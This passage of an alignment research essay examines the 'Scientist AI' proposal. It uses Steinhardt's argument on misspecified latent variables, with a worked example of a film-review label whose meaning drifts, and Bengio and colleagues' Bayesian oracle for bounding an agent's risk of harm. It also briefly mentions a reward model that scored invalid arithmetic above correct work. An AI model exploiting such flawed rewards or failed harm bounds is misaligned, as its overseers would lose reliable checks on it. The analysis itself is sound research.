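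This would remove one of the ambiguities in Hu and colleagues' sampler, where "about a movie review" has a probability of 26% for subjective sentences because the sampler writes it that often. A Scientist AI would instead give the probability that the statement "this text is about a film" is true, which is close to 1 for every sentence in the dataset. A user could then see that the statement is a poor reason for either label, because a statement that is equally probable under both cannot explain the difference between them.

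Treating text as evidence also changes which statements the prior favors. A language model assigns a sentence high probability if people tend to write such sentences. A Scientist AI would instead infer why somebody wrote it, allowing for the possibility that the writer was mistaken or wanted to persuade. It would then assign a low probability to a common falsehood being true, even though people are likely to repeat it. This depends on the system learning to distinguish what people say from what is true, which training on text alone does not guarantee.

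### When a latent variable changes its meaning

Jacob Steinhardt raised a general difficulty for this hope in a 2017 essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. He argued that machine learning is good at predicting observed data, but we often care about something unobserved, such as a scientific theory or a person's values. A misspecified model can predict the observations well while inferring the latent variable incorrectly, so the variable may not represent what we named it after.

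Suppose a model explains each label in the film review data with one latent statement, "this sentence expresses an opinion", and 5% of the snippets from the review site state plain facts, such as a film's running time. The dataset labels those snippets subjective anyway. If the statement keeps its intended meaning, the model gives each of their labels a probability of 0.01. If the statement comes to mean "this sentence is from a review", that probability rises to 0.99. With 1,000 review snippets, 50 of them favor the second meaning by a factor of 99 each, or about 10^100 in total, and more data of the same kind would increase that total. The model predicts the labels better after the change, but its explanations describe a running time as an opinion.

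The arithmetic rewards failed in a similar way, with the base model scoring invalid text higher than correct calculations. Anyone who reads the chain can see that fault, but a statement whose meaning has shifted is harder to notice because it still looks like a sensible reason.

One reply is to give the model more variables. A second statement, "this sentence comes from a review site", can account for the effect of the source, so the first can keep its intended meaning. Scientist AI's broad space of theories would help in this way, as would its separation of what people say from what is true. But a larger space only makes the right explanation available. If two sets of meanings predict the observations equally well, which one the model favors depends on the prior.

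Direct observations of some latent statements would narrow the choice. If people labeled a few hundred sentences, including plain facts from reviews, by whether they really express an opinion, the shifted meaning would predict some of the labels wrongly. This works for statements that people can judge, but it helps less with the claims for which we would most want a Scientist AI, because nobody can label those.

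Another reply is to be cautious about the theories that remain. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues search the plausible theories for one that predicts a high risk of harm from an action, and use it to bound the probability of that harm. One theory that predicts low risk therefore isn't enough to permit the action. The bound assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. In the case Steinhardt raises, it isn't, so the guarantee no longer applies, though a pessimistic theory may still give a useful warning.
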